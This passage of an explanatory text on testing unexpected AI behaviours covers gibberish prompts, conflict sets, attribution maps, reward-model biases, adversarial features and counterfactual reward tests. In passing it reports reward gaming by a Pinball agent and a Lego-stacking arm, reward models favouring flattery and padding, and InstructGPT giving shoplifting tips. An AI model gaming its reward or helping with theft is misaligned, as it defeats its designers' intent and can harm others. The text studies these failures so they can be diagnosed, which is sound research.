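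4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037.

But the experimenter will accept any of the ten categories, which raises the probability to 0.037. Someone who tries 100 strings should expect to find three or four words, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. These would look quite convincing in a figure that left out the other strings.

More strings will pass by chance if some subjects are more common than others. If 30% of the pictures generated from gibberish show birds and the other nine categories share the rest equally, about ten strings in 100 will pass, and about eight of those will seem to mean "bird".

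A retest removes most such accidents. The experimenter makes four new pictures from each apparent word and requires at least three to show the same subject as before. With ten equally likely categories, a meaningless string has a 0.0037 probability of passing, while a string that produces birds 90% of the time has a probability of about 0.95.

Retesting can't rule out Bach's explanation, however. The calculation treats the four pictures as independent, but if a random string has a fixed place in CLIP's space, its pictures may resemble one another every time. The experimenter therefore also needs a control group of strings from a random-letter generator, to see whether they do equally well.

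### What later experiments found

OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so nobody can rerun the original experiment there. But later work on other models makes some of the explanations more likely.

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues gave another generator, Midjourney, 130 prompts that they expected it not to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They found ten "default images" that recurred across unrelated prompts. Birds were a common motif, and one default image was a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Someone who had tried only one of the prompts that produced birds could easily have concluded that it was a word for birds.

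Simonen and colleagues note that this is unlike a vocabulary, because several unrelated prompts produce one image and one prompt can produce several. The similarity also depended partly on their using the same random seed throughout. When they changed the seed, a prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs. The birds could be a coincidence, since Midjourney isn't DALL-E 2, but they are a good reason to ask how often *other* gibberish gave birds in DALL-E 2.

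*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) included the control strings that the 2022 study lacked. Fraser built 200 nonsense words from sound clusters with familiar associations in English, such as the "cr-" of "crash" and "crumble", and compared them with 100 random pronounceable strings and 50 unpronounceable ones. Fraser generated 16 pictures from each string with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator. A string's score was the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 pictures in the experiment, came from the same string. This is a sensible measure of whether a string has a subject of its own, because a default image shared by many strings would tend to lower the score.

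The constructed words averaged 0.37, the pronounceable controls 0.21 and the unpronounceable ones 0.14. The difference between the constructed words and the pronounceable controls is very unlikely to be chance. The perfect scores are much weaker evidence. Seven of the 200 constructed words got one, but so did three of the 150 controls, including "wtxmtb". At the controls' rate of 2%, one would expect four perfect scores among 200 strings.

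Fraser then searched for real words that could explain the perfect scores. For example, "skogum" produced pictures of forests, and *skog* is Swedish for forest. Fraser kept three constructed words after this search, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix". That seems too generous, because Fraser had rejected "crashor" for containing "crash", and the same rule would exclude "crashax" and "broomix". The same problem may affect the averages, since the parts Fraser combined can also spell "sloth", "skunk" and "drudge". The experiment supports the view that familiar fragments influence the pictures, but it doesn't show that sounds do so without help from whole words.

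*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison. People tend to match the made-up word "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. To test whether models do the same, the researchers built 648 nonsense words by rule, half from letters with "sharp" associations ("kitaki") and half from letters with "round" ones ("bodubo"). They then used CLIP to score how sharp or round the pictures were that Stable Diffusion generated from these words. When one word was drawn at random from each half, the sharp-lettered word scored as sharper 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

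They also asked people to match pictures to the words behind them. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" but only 55% of the time for pairs drawn at random from the 648. The effect appeared in both cases, but testing only the famous pair would have made it look much larger than it usually is.

Even this result may depend on the measure. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025) used a different one, based on which of two shapes CLIP attended to. One version of CLIP could tell the shapes apart for real adjectives but performed at chance on nonsense words, and another attended more to round shapes whatever the word.

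Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a search program to find ten-token gibberish prompts that made a language model produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary piece of text. In 73% of the 208 prompts they analysed, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation. The last token was almost never replaceable, and it often led naturally into the continuation. Of the other tokens, some were keywords loosely connected to the topic, so that "Iran" could replace "Tehran", while many were fillers that unrelated tokens could replace. Ordinary prompts showed some of the same effects, which suggests that the gibberish worked through the model's normal handling of text rather than through a separate code.

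The search considered up to 256 candidates in each of up to 50 rounds, or up to 12,800 candidates per prompt. The results therefore show that an extensive search can find effective gibberish, but they can't show how common such strings are.

On this evidence, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" probably did produce birds fairly reliably, because it resembles Latin bird names. There is little reason to believe that DALL-E 2 had a wider vocabulary of this kind, or that the writing in its pictures was meaningful. How to classify the behaviour depends on its cause. If a fragment of a bird's name drives the pictures, it is an unintended cue and possibly a shortcut, although a person asked to draw an "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might also draw an animal. If the model was falling back on a default image, that is closer to a breakdown of ability. If the string produced birds by chance, there is no learned behaviour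 to classify.

### A short procedure

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare some current AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

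For a suspected behaviour in a model, the same lesson leads to five steps:

1. **Define the behaviour first.** *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) recommends one to three sentences in measurable terms, with a threshold for success and a list of lookalikes that don't count. For the bird string, this could be "at least three of four pictures show a bird, and flying insects don't count".
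2. **Sample at random.** Draw the strings by lot from all the writing in a large set of pictures, with a fixed rule for reading unclear letters.
3. **Count every failure.** Report how many strings were tried, including those that gave nothing recognisable.
4. **Run matched controls.** Use strings of similar length and appearance that did not come from the pictures, and have someone label the results without knowing which strings are which.
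5. **Retest the successes.** Make new pictures with new random seeds, and keep the definition from the first step.

The important result is the difference between the two groups' pass rates. If 12 of 100 strings from the pictures pass and 11 of 100 controls do too, the strings are no different from the controls in any way that matters, however good the best one looks. If 40 strings pass and only 11 controls do, the difference needs explaining. The rate doesn't have to be high. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were a real habit because the word had become much more common than before, even though most answers didn't include it.

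## Finding the cue that drives the behaviour

People can observe a real behaviour and still explain it wrongly. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, apparently satisfying a commission of experts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to slight changes in the questioner's posture.

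Pfungst's test worked because it separated the right answer from a questioner who knew it, two things that had always gone together. Researchers look for a model's cue in much the same way. They collect test cases in which two cues point to different answers, or edit one feature of an input. They also map which parts of the input contributed to an output, and read or alter the network's internal activity.

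### Test cases in which cues disagree

A conflict set consists of test cases built so that the intended feature and a suspected cue lead to different answers. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs. In 950, the animal has its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. The table compares three invented rules.

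| Rule | 950 usual pictures | 50 conflicting pictures | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 950 right | 0 right | 95% |
| Shape only | 912 right | 48 right | 96% |
| Shape, or background if the shape is unclear | 950 right | 48 right | 99.8% |

On an ordinary test, the background rule scores 95% and the shape rule 96%, a difference few engineers would investigate. On the conflicting pictures, they score 0% and 96%. Fifty of these pictures are enough to distinguish the two rules. If a model gets 48 of them right, its true success rate is probably between 87% and 99%, which rules out the background rule.

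The third rule, which uses the background only when the shape is unclear, is harder to detect. If the shape rule's 40 mistakes all come from pictures with unclear shapes, and the model can identify those pictures, using the background for them corrects 38 of the mistakes. The conflict set can't distinguish this rule from the shape rule. Passing a conflict set therefore shows that the suspected cue doesn't override the intended one, but the model may still use it.

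Failing can also be misleading. A model might mislabel a cow on sand only because the picture is unusual. If the only possible labels are "cow" and "camel", every mistake is "camel", which is also the answer a model relying on the background would give. Adding a third animal, such as a goat, helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model labels cows on sand "camel" and hardly ever "goat", it is probably relying on the sand. Another control is to show the cow on a background that isn't associated with any of the animals, such as a car park.

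For language models, the conflicting cues can be a sentence's pattern and its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 examples built from facts. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech, so facts about countries followed one pattern and facts about genres another. The researchers then tested the models on facts written in the pattern of a different kind. The largest model they tested, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in a borrowed one.

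The model clearly used the pattern, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, with phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the model should give. A person who studied the same examples might well have learned to use it too. It is more worrying that the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the same rate as with synonyms.

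They found signs of the same reliance in models they had not fine-tuned. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction followed a pattern from another domain. The effect varied a lot. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Editing one feature

Editing an input is a more direct test than collecting unusual ones. If changing only one feature changes the model's output, then the output depends on that feature, at least for that input.

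Reward models are good subjects for this method. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores another model's answers during training, so if it favours a cue by accident, the other model can learn to produce that cue. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding doesn't make an answer wrong, so a reward model without a length bias should score the padded answer above the incorrect one as often as it scores the short correct answer above it.

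All five models showed a bias, but not in the same direction. An older model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but chose the padded correct ones at a high rate. Several newer models were instead more likely to score an incorrect answer above a correct one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Checking only whether padding *raised* the scores would have missed the bias in these newer models.

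Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored an incorrect answer higher without the hedge than with it, which is the opposite of what is needed if models are to admit doubt.

Edits seldom change only one thing. Padding an answer can also change its tone or style, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models. They reduced this problem by using the same model to write all three answers. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses another control, comparing two rewrites of the same content so that any effect of rewriting applies to both.

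An edit can also turn an ordinary test into a conflict set. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a flattering phrase to the worse answer in each pair of already ranked answers. A reward model that relies on quality should still choose the better answer, while one that relies on flattery will start to choose the worse one.

### Attribution maps and the copyright tag

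Conflict sets and edits can only test a cue that someone already suspects. Attribution maps can reveal one that nobody has thought of. They give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output, and for a picture, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map. In one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores R_p of all the pixels p add up to the classifier's output f(x):

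Σ R_p = f(x).

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare two image classifiers, a deep neural network and one based on Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object, and did very well on its test pictures of horses.

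For some horse pictures, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left-hand corner. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and was distinctive of them. The test pictures had the tags too, so the test could not expose the problem. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the tags for many years.

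Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the cue by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that they showed horses but hardly affected the neural network, so damage to the pictures did not explain the drop. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The classifier used several cues to recognise horses, although people often retell the story as if it used only the copyright tag. A rule that used only the tag would have missed about four-fifths of the horses. When the researchers used a program to group similar heat maps, they found that the classifier also relied on horses with riders, and on hurdles and other things that appear in riding scenes. The tag was still a strong enough cue to make the classifier label a picture of a Ferrari as a horse.

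*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) repeated the exercise with another kind of detector, trained to treat horses as anomalies. The detector's heat maps also highlighted the tags, along with bars, grids and fences. Nothing available to the detector indicated that these useful features would be unwanted later.

One serious limit of attribution maps is that a person has to notice what is odd about them. In the horse study, the neural network that seemed to rely on the right things was using strips at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The engineers had added these strips to make the pictures square, and in pictures of aeroplanes they were usually plain blue. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without spotting this, and found it only when the program grouped the maps. Changing how they filled in the edges then had a strong effect on the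 network's output.

A heat map shows which part of an image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights a cow's flank, the network could be relying on the outline, the colour or the texture of the hide, and only a further test can show which.

An odd heat map does not always mean that the model learned a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played the video game Pinball, and its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch, without triggering the tilt penalty. The network was using the part of the screen relevant to the score it was trained on, so its behaviour looks more like a specification failure.

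### A cue outside the lungs

Establishing that a model uses a cue takes more than one kind of test, as work on medical images shows. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals. Zech and colleagues (2018) spotted this from heat maps of the scans, which highlighted a metal token that technicians at different hospitals had placed in slightly different positions. Geirhos and colleagues report that the classifier also did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

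Knowing only which hospital a scan came from can be enough to predict pneumonia better than chance. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have pneumonia, but only 50 of 1,000 at hospital B. A rule that ignores the lungs gives every scan from A the same high risk score and every scan from B the same low one. If a sick patient and a healthy patient are picked at random from the two hospitals combined, and ties are broken with a coin, this rule ranks the sick patient higher 72% of the time. Within either hospital, it does so only 50% of the time, which is chance.

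Researchers can use the same comparison to test whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute such as a patient's sex or race. They can compare sick women with healthy women, and sick men with healthy men, because they can't edit a patient's sex in an X-ray while holding everything else fixed. If the model does much worse within each group than across them, it was probably relying partly on sex. Being able to predict sex from the scan or from the network's activity doesn't establish this, because a model may contain information that it never uses.

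A model that does well within each group may still be using the attribute alongside other evidence, like the classifier that falls back on the background. If a disease is more common in one group, some use of the attribute may improve the diagnosis. Testing the model can't settle whether doctors should allow that.

### Reading and altering the inside of a network

As a network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a cue in these and then try to remove it. Fein and colleagues collected the activations h⁺ that a reward model produced for padded answers and the activations h⁻ for short ones. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

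p = (average of h⁺ − average of h⁻) / its length.

This gives a direction p along which padded and short answers differ. To remove it from the activations h of a new answer, they subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Finding such a direction shows that the information is present, and removing the direction tests whether the score depends on that information. Here it did. With the length direction removed, the reward models were much less likely to penalise or favour an answer for its padding, and they were no worse at choosing between short answers. Removing the hedging direction also worked well. The models then scored a direct answer above a hedged one when they had ranked the answers correctly, and a hedged answer above a direct one when they had ranked them wrongly.

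The method worked much less well for flattery and for sensitivity to the style of particular models, which suggests that no single direction captures them. A failed removal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a cue, because the model may represent the cue in a more complicated way.

Successfully removing a direction can also mislead, because the direction may encode more than the cue the experimenter meant to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, so suppressing one can shift training pressure to another. Flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely substitutes for length. An experimenter who removes one cue should therefore retest the others.

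### When a cue is spurious

These tests can show that a model's output depends on a cue. Calling the cue *spurious* is a further claim, and the word has at least three senses.

A correlation is spurious in the statistical sense if it is a coincidence in the data that disappears in a larger or newer sample. Bell and Wang's example is a link between the phase of the moon and air quality in a small dataset. A correlation is spurious in the causal sense if neither thing causes the other, even if the link is perfectly stable. For example, the height of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Changing the tides would not change how bright the night is, but someone with a tide table could still predict bright nights quite well. A cue is spurious in the normative sense if the model *should not* use it, perhaps because it is irrelevant to the task or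 unfair to someone.

Formal definitions usually combine the first two senses, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) does by covering both coincidence and an outside common cause. They are worth separating here because a coincidence won't hold in new data, whereas a stable non-causal link may keep a model's predictions accurate for years.

In practice, researchers mostly call a correlation "spurious" to say that a model should not rely on it. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some papers gave more than one. In 126 papers, the concern was that the correlation might not hold on new data. In 104 it was irrelevance to the task, in 80 it was harm, and in 53 it was that a person would not use the same cue. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition.

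Requiring a cue to hold on new data involves a judgement about which situations matter, since no cue holds in every imaginable one. Grass is a poor cue for cows if the classifier has to work on beaches, but it may be a good one for a farmer whose camera only points at a pasture.

The copyright tag is an unusually easy case because it is spurious in all three senses. It coincided with horses only because of where the pictures came from, adding one to a photograph of a car does not change what the photograph shows, and nobody wants a horse detector to use it. Other cues are unwanted but useful. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove for a class of statistical models that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. The third rule for cows and camels shows how this could happen, since using the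 background raised its score from 96% to 99.8%.

Length is a similar case. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models agree less with people's preferences. The methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. Length was partly a sign of quality, so weakening its link to reward also reduced the reward for some of what the raters wanted.

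People systematically prefer answers that agree with what they already believe, so a reward model that scores flattery highly may have correctly learned the preferences in its data. In that case the cue is unwanted but the fault is in the ratings, and testing the reward model alone cannot show this.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Finding the cue is harder when people can't perceive it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change that people could not see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many such errors come from patterns that do predict the right answer. Researchers had first taken the errors for flaws in the networks.

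They start with a task that has two possible labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f measures something about a picture x as a number. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Their argument then goes as follows:

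1. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.
2. Ordinary collections of pictures contain features that are useful but not robust.
3. Networks therefore learn to rely on these features.
4. An opponent can reverse them with a tiny change, and the network's answer changes too.

The second and third steps needed evidence. Ilyas and colleagues took a trained classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that the classifier put it in a different category, then gave it that category's label. To a person, the whole dataset would seem mislabelled, since a picture now labelled "cat" might still look like a dog.

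They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% by chance. In a harder version, they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned to recognise the correct categories from patterns that people don't notice.

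The paper also concludes that as long as networks rely on such features, an attribution map that makes sense to people can't also be faithful to the network. A tidy map may look convincing because it leaves out the patterns the network used.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network and not patterns in the data. Nakkiran searched for small changes to pictures that would fool one network but leave ten others unaffected. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while an ordinary attack transferred 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the changed pictures with their new labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly.

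Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to explain every adversarial example. If some come from useful features, repairing the quirks won't remove the problem. That seems right, and Nakkiran's result supports their view of why other attacks transfer between networks.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the second network was indirectly learning from the first, whose training labels had been correct. Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that Ilyas and colleagues conceded this point but answered that the first network could have passed on only its non-robust features. This is a fair answer to the charge that the features don't exist, but it leaves open how widely useful they are.

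Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this by training networks in three other ways that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They measured each network's performance with only robust or only non-robust features, as a share of its performance on the full pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four training methods was 79% with robust features and 31% with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

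Their test may be too strict. They extracted the features from a network trained with labels, and a method that learns to fill in gaps may not pick up the same ones. Buckner points out that some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real markings on one another that most people can't.

Buckner proposes that some of these patterns may be *artefacts*, systematic patterns produced by the way an instrument interacts with what it measures, rather than real features of the world or random noise. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps show where the sun was, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where the flickering light reliably set off a visual migraine. During that time, the migraine's jagged pattern was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

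An artefact can be a useful cue for one purpose and dangerous for another. When engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot marks the time of the jump accurately but exaggerates its height. Buckner suggests that the overshoot could help someone measure a patient's heart rate from an electrical recording, but could cause serious mistakes if they used the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage.

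Buckner recommends telling artefacts from real patterns by finding out which kinds of network produce which features, and by checking whether very different methods find the same feature. Li and colleagues' experiment is in effect a check of the second kind, and it counts somewhat in favour of calling these features artefacts. The longer version of Buckner's paper adds a causal check. If scientists can control an outcome by changing the pattern in the world, for example by making a protein fold differently, the pattern is more than a by-product of the network. Buckner thinks this check may be too demanding for some sciences.

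Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a more practical measure for separating patterns in the data from quirks of one network. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and compare the copies' average output for a picture before and after the alteration. A score near 1 means the outputs for the two versions differ as much as they would for ordinary pictures from the two categories, so the alteration has probably changed a pattern in the data. A score near 0 means the alteration has exploited a quirk of the original network.

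They found that many of the weakest attacks exploited quirks, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive patterns. The quirks were fragile. After random cropping, small rotations and similar changes, about 86% of the pictures designed not to transfer went back to their original label, whereas about 95% of those from an ordinary attack kept the wrong one.

The same comparison could help with other surprising behaviours. If a strange input has the same effect on several separately trained copies, the cause is more likely to be in the data than in a quirk of one network. The effect could still be an artefact, since copies with the same design would probably share it.

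## Checking what training rewarded

Finding the cue behind a behaviour doesn't explain why the model learned to use it. A chatbot that flatters people may have picked up the habit by accident, or its training may have scored flattering answers above frank ones. The next step is therefore to check the training signal.

In the counterfactual reward test, an investigator takes the situation in which the model misbehaved and asks whether training would have scored its behaviour above or below the behaviour the designers wanted. The test is called counterfactual because the wanted behaviour never happened. Shah and colleagues reason this way about the language model InstructGPT and its advice on shoplifting.

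### Running the test

Call the situation x, the observed behaviour b and the intended behaviour b*. If R(x, b) is the score that training gives to b in situation x, the test looks at the difference

Δ = R(x, b) − R(x, b*).

If Δ is above zero, training favoured the unwanted behaviour and the specification failed. If Δ is below zero, the signal was right about x and the model generalised wrongly. Getting a Δ worth trusting takes some care:

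1. Describe x in full, including any standing instructions the model had, because some rewards apply only under certain instructions.
2. Write down b* before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is easy to pick the alternative that gives the expected verdict.
3. Recover the training signal as it was at the time, with all its parts and their weights.
4. Score both behaviours, adding up the rewards over the whole run if the model is an agent.
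5. Find out whether training ever scored anything like x.

The Lego arm shows why reward over the whole run matters. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. If the two blocks are the same size, that face ends up at about the same height whether the arm flips the red block or stacks it, so the two end results would earn about the same reward. The arm presumably learned to flip the block because it could do that sooner and more reliably than it could stack it.

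| Case | Observed behaviour | Intended behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego arm flips the block | Higher total reward | Lower total reward | Specification failure |
| CoinRun agent runs past a relocated coin | 0 | 10 | Wrong generalisation |
| Chatbot answers a harmful question, and raters split | 5 of 10 raters prefer it | 5 of 10 raters prefer it | The signal failed to favour the intended behaviour |
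| Chatbot answers a kind of question that no rater ever saw | Unknown | Unknown | None until someone collects ratings |

The last two rows are invented. The CoinRun agent never encountered a relocated coin in training either, but its reward was a formula that anyone can apply to a new level. Raters are harder to consult after training. New ratings are good evidence of what the original raters would have said only if the new raters resemble them and follow the same instructions.

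A split among raters is a different problem from the tie in CoinRun's training levels, where two rules led to the same behaviour. Raters who compare an answer with a refusal are judging two different behaviours, so if they split evenly when the designers wanted a refusal, the scoring is at fault, even if it never favoured the answer.

### InstructGPT and the shoplifter

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank between four and nine model answers to each prompt. It trained a reward model on the rankings, then used that model's scores to train InstructGPT by reinforcement learning. OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But when someone asked how to steal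 from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips, including switching bar codes.

Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of InstructGPT's training examples, and the model kept following it when it should have declined. Or the raters may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model learned the behaviour they rewarded.

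The instructions to the raters favour the second explanation. During training, OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". Anyone who used the evaluation ratings to reconstruct the training signal would therefore get the wrong answer.

However, the instructions don't establish how raters actually judged such answers. Shah and colleagues report a message in which one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that these ratings were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. The published figures are consistent with that guess but don't confirm it. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompt. OpenAI had only one person rate most comparisons, so even the full records might not show whether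 raters would have disagreed on a particular question.

The reward model's training rule shows what noisy ratings would do. For a pair of answers, the rule adjusts the scores r to make the quantity

−log σ(r(x, b) − r(x, b*))

small when raters prefer b, where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If a share p of raters prefer b, and there are many such ratings, the average is smallest when the scores differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). With p = 0.9, the difference is about 2.2. With p = 0.6 it is 0.4, and with an even split it is zero. Noisy ratings would thus have given InstructGPT little reason either to answer or to decline. Its habit of answering innocuous questions could then have decided the matter, so the two explanations may each be partly right.

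InstructGPT had two scorers, human raters and a reward model. In the last stage of training, only the reward model scored InstructGPT's answers to 31,000 prompts. The test therefore has to be run separately on the raters and the reward model. Suppose raters consistently preferred refusals, but the reward model had seen too few of them and scored the shoplifting tips higher. Then the reward model generalised wrongly, and InstructGPT learned correctly from a faulty reward. Collecting more ratings of answers to harmful questions would fix this. If the raters really did prefer the tips, they would need new instructions instead.

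This was probably a specification failure. OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted, and even if raters had split evenly, the training signal would not have favoured refusing. OpenAI knew this was a compromise and wrote that training the model to put harmlessness first would require difficult design decisions, which it left to future work. Still, most raters may have ignored the instruction and preferred refusals, so Shah and colleagues are right to list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. They expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grew more complex, because researchers would find it harder to analyse the scores given in training and to work out what scores training would have given in other cases.

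Two of InstructGPT's smaller faults are easier to classify. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it discussed several theories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests a different cause for each. OpenAI had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so they may have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge one. A hedged answer about the pumpkin therefore probably scored well in training, while a serious answer about socks would probably have scored badly if anyone had rated it. Both explanations are guesses, but they would be easy to check by showing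 raters a few such pairs of answers under the original instructions.

### The goblin inquiry

OpenAI's account of its goblin inquiry, published on 29 April 2026, is an unusually detailed example of a company checking its own rewards. The inquiry began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found the 175% rise in "goblin" and a 52% rise in "gremlin". These increases did not seem alarming at the time, and the company looked harder only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

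The second look showed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that gave the model a written instruction to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". Dividing Nerdy's 66.7% share of goblin mentions by its 2.5% share of responses, and doing the same for everything else, gives each rate relative to the average:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- Everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
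- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. OpenAI reasonably took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have affected all answers more evenly. But the difference doesn't show that the reward was responsible. The Nerdy instruction asked for playful language, so a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might also mention them more often under it.

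In a separate audit, OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16 of them. If the reward had been equally likely to favour or disfavour those words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even if there were only 21 datasets.

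This audit is close to a counterfactual reward test, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the creature. The intended behaviour was presumably a playful answer without a stock creature. The outputs without goblins may often have been duller too, and could have scored lower for that reason. Comparing the scores of an answer before and after editing out the creature, with the rest of the joke unchanged, would separate the two effects. OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in its account.

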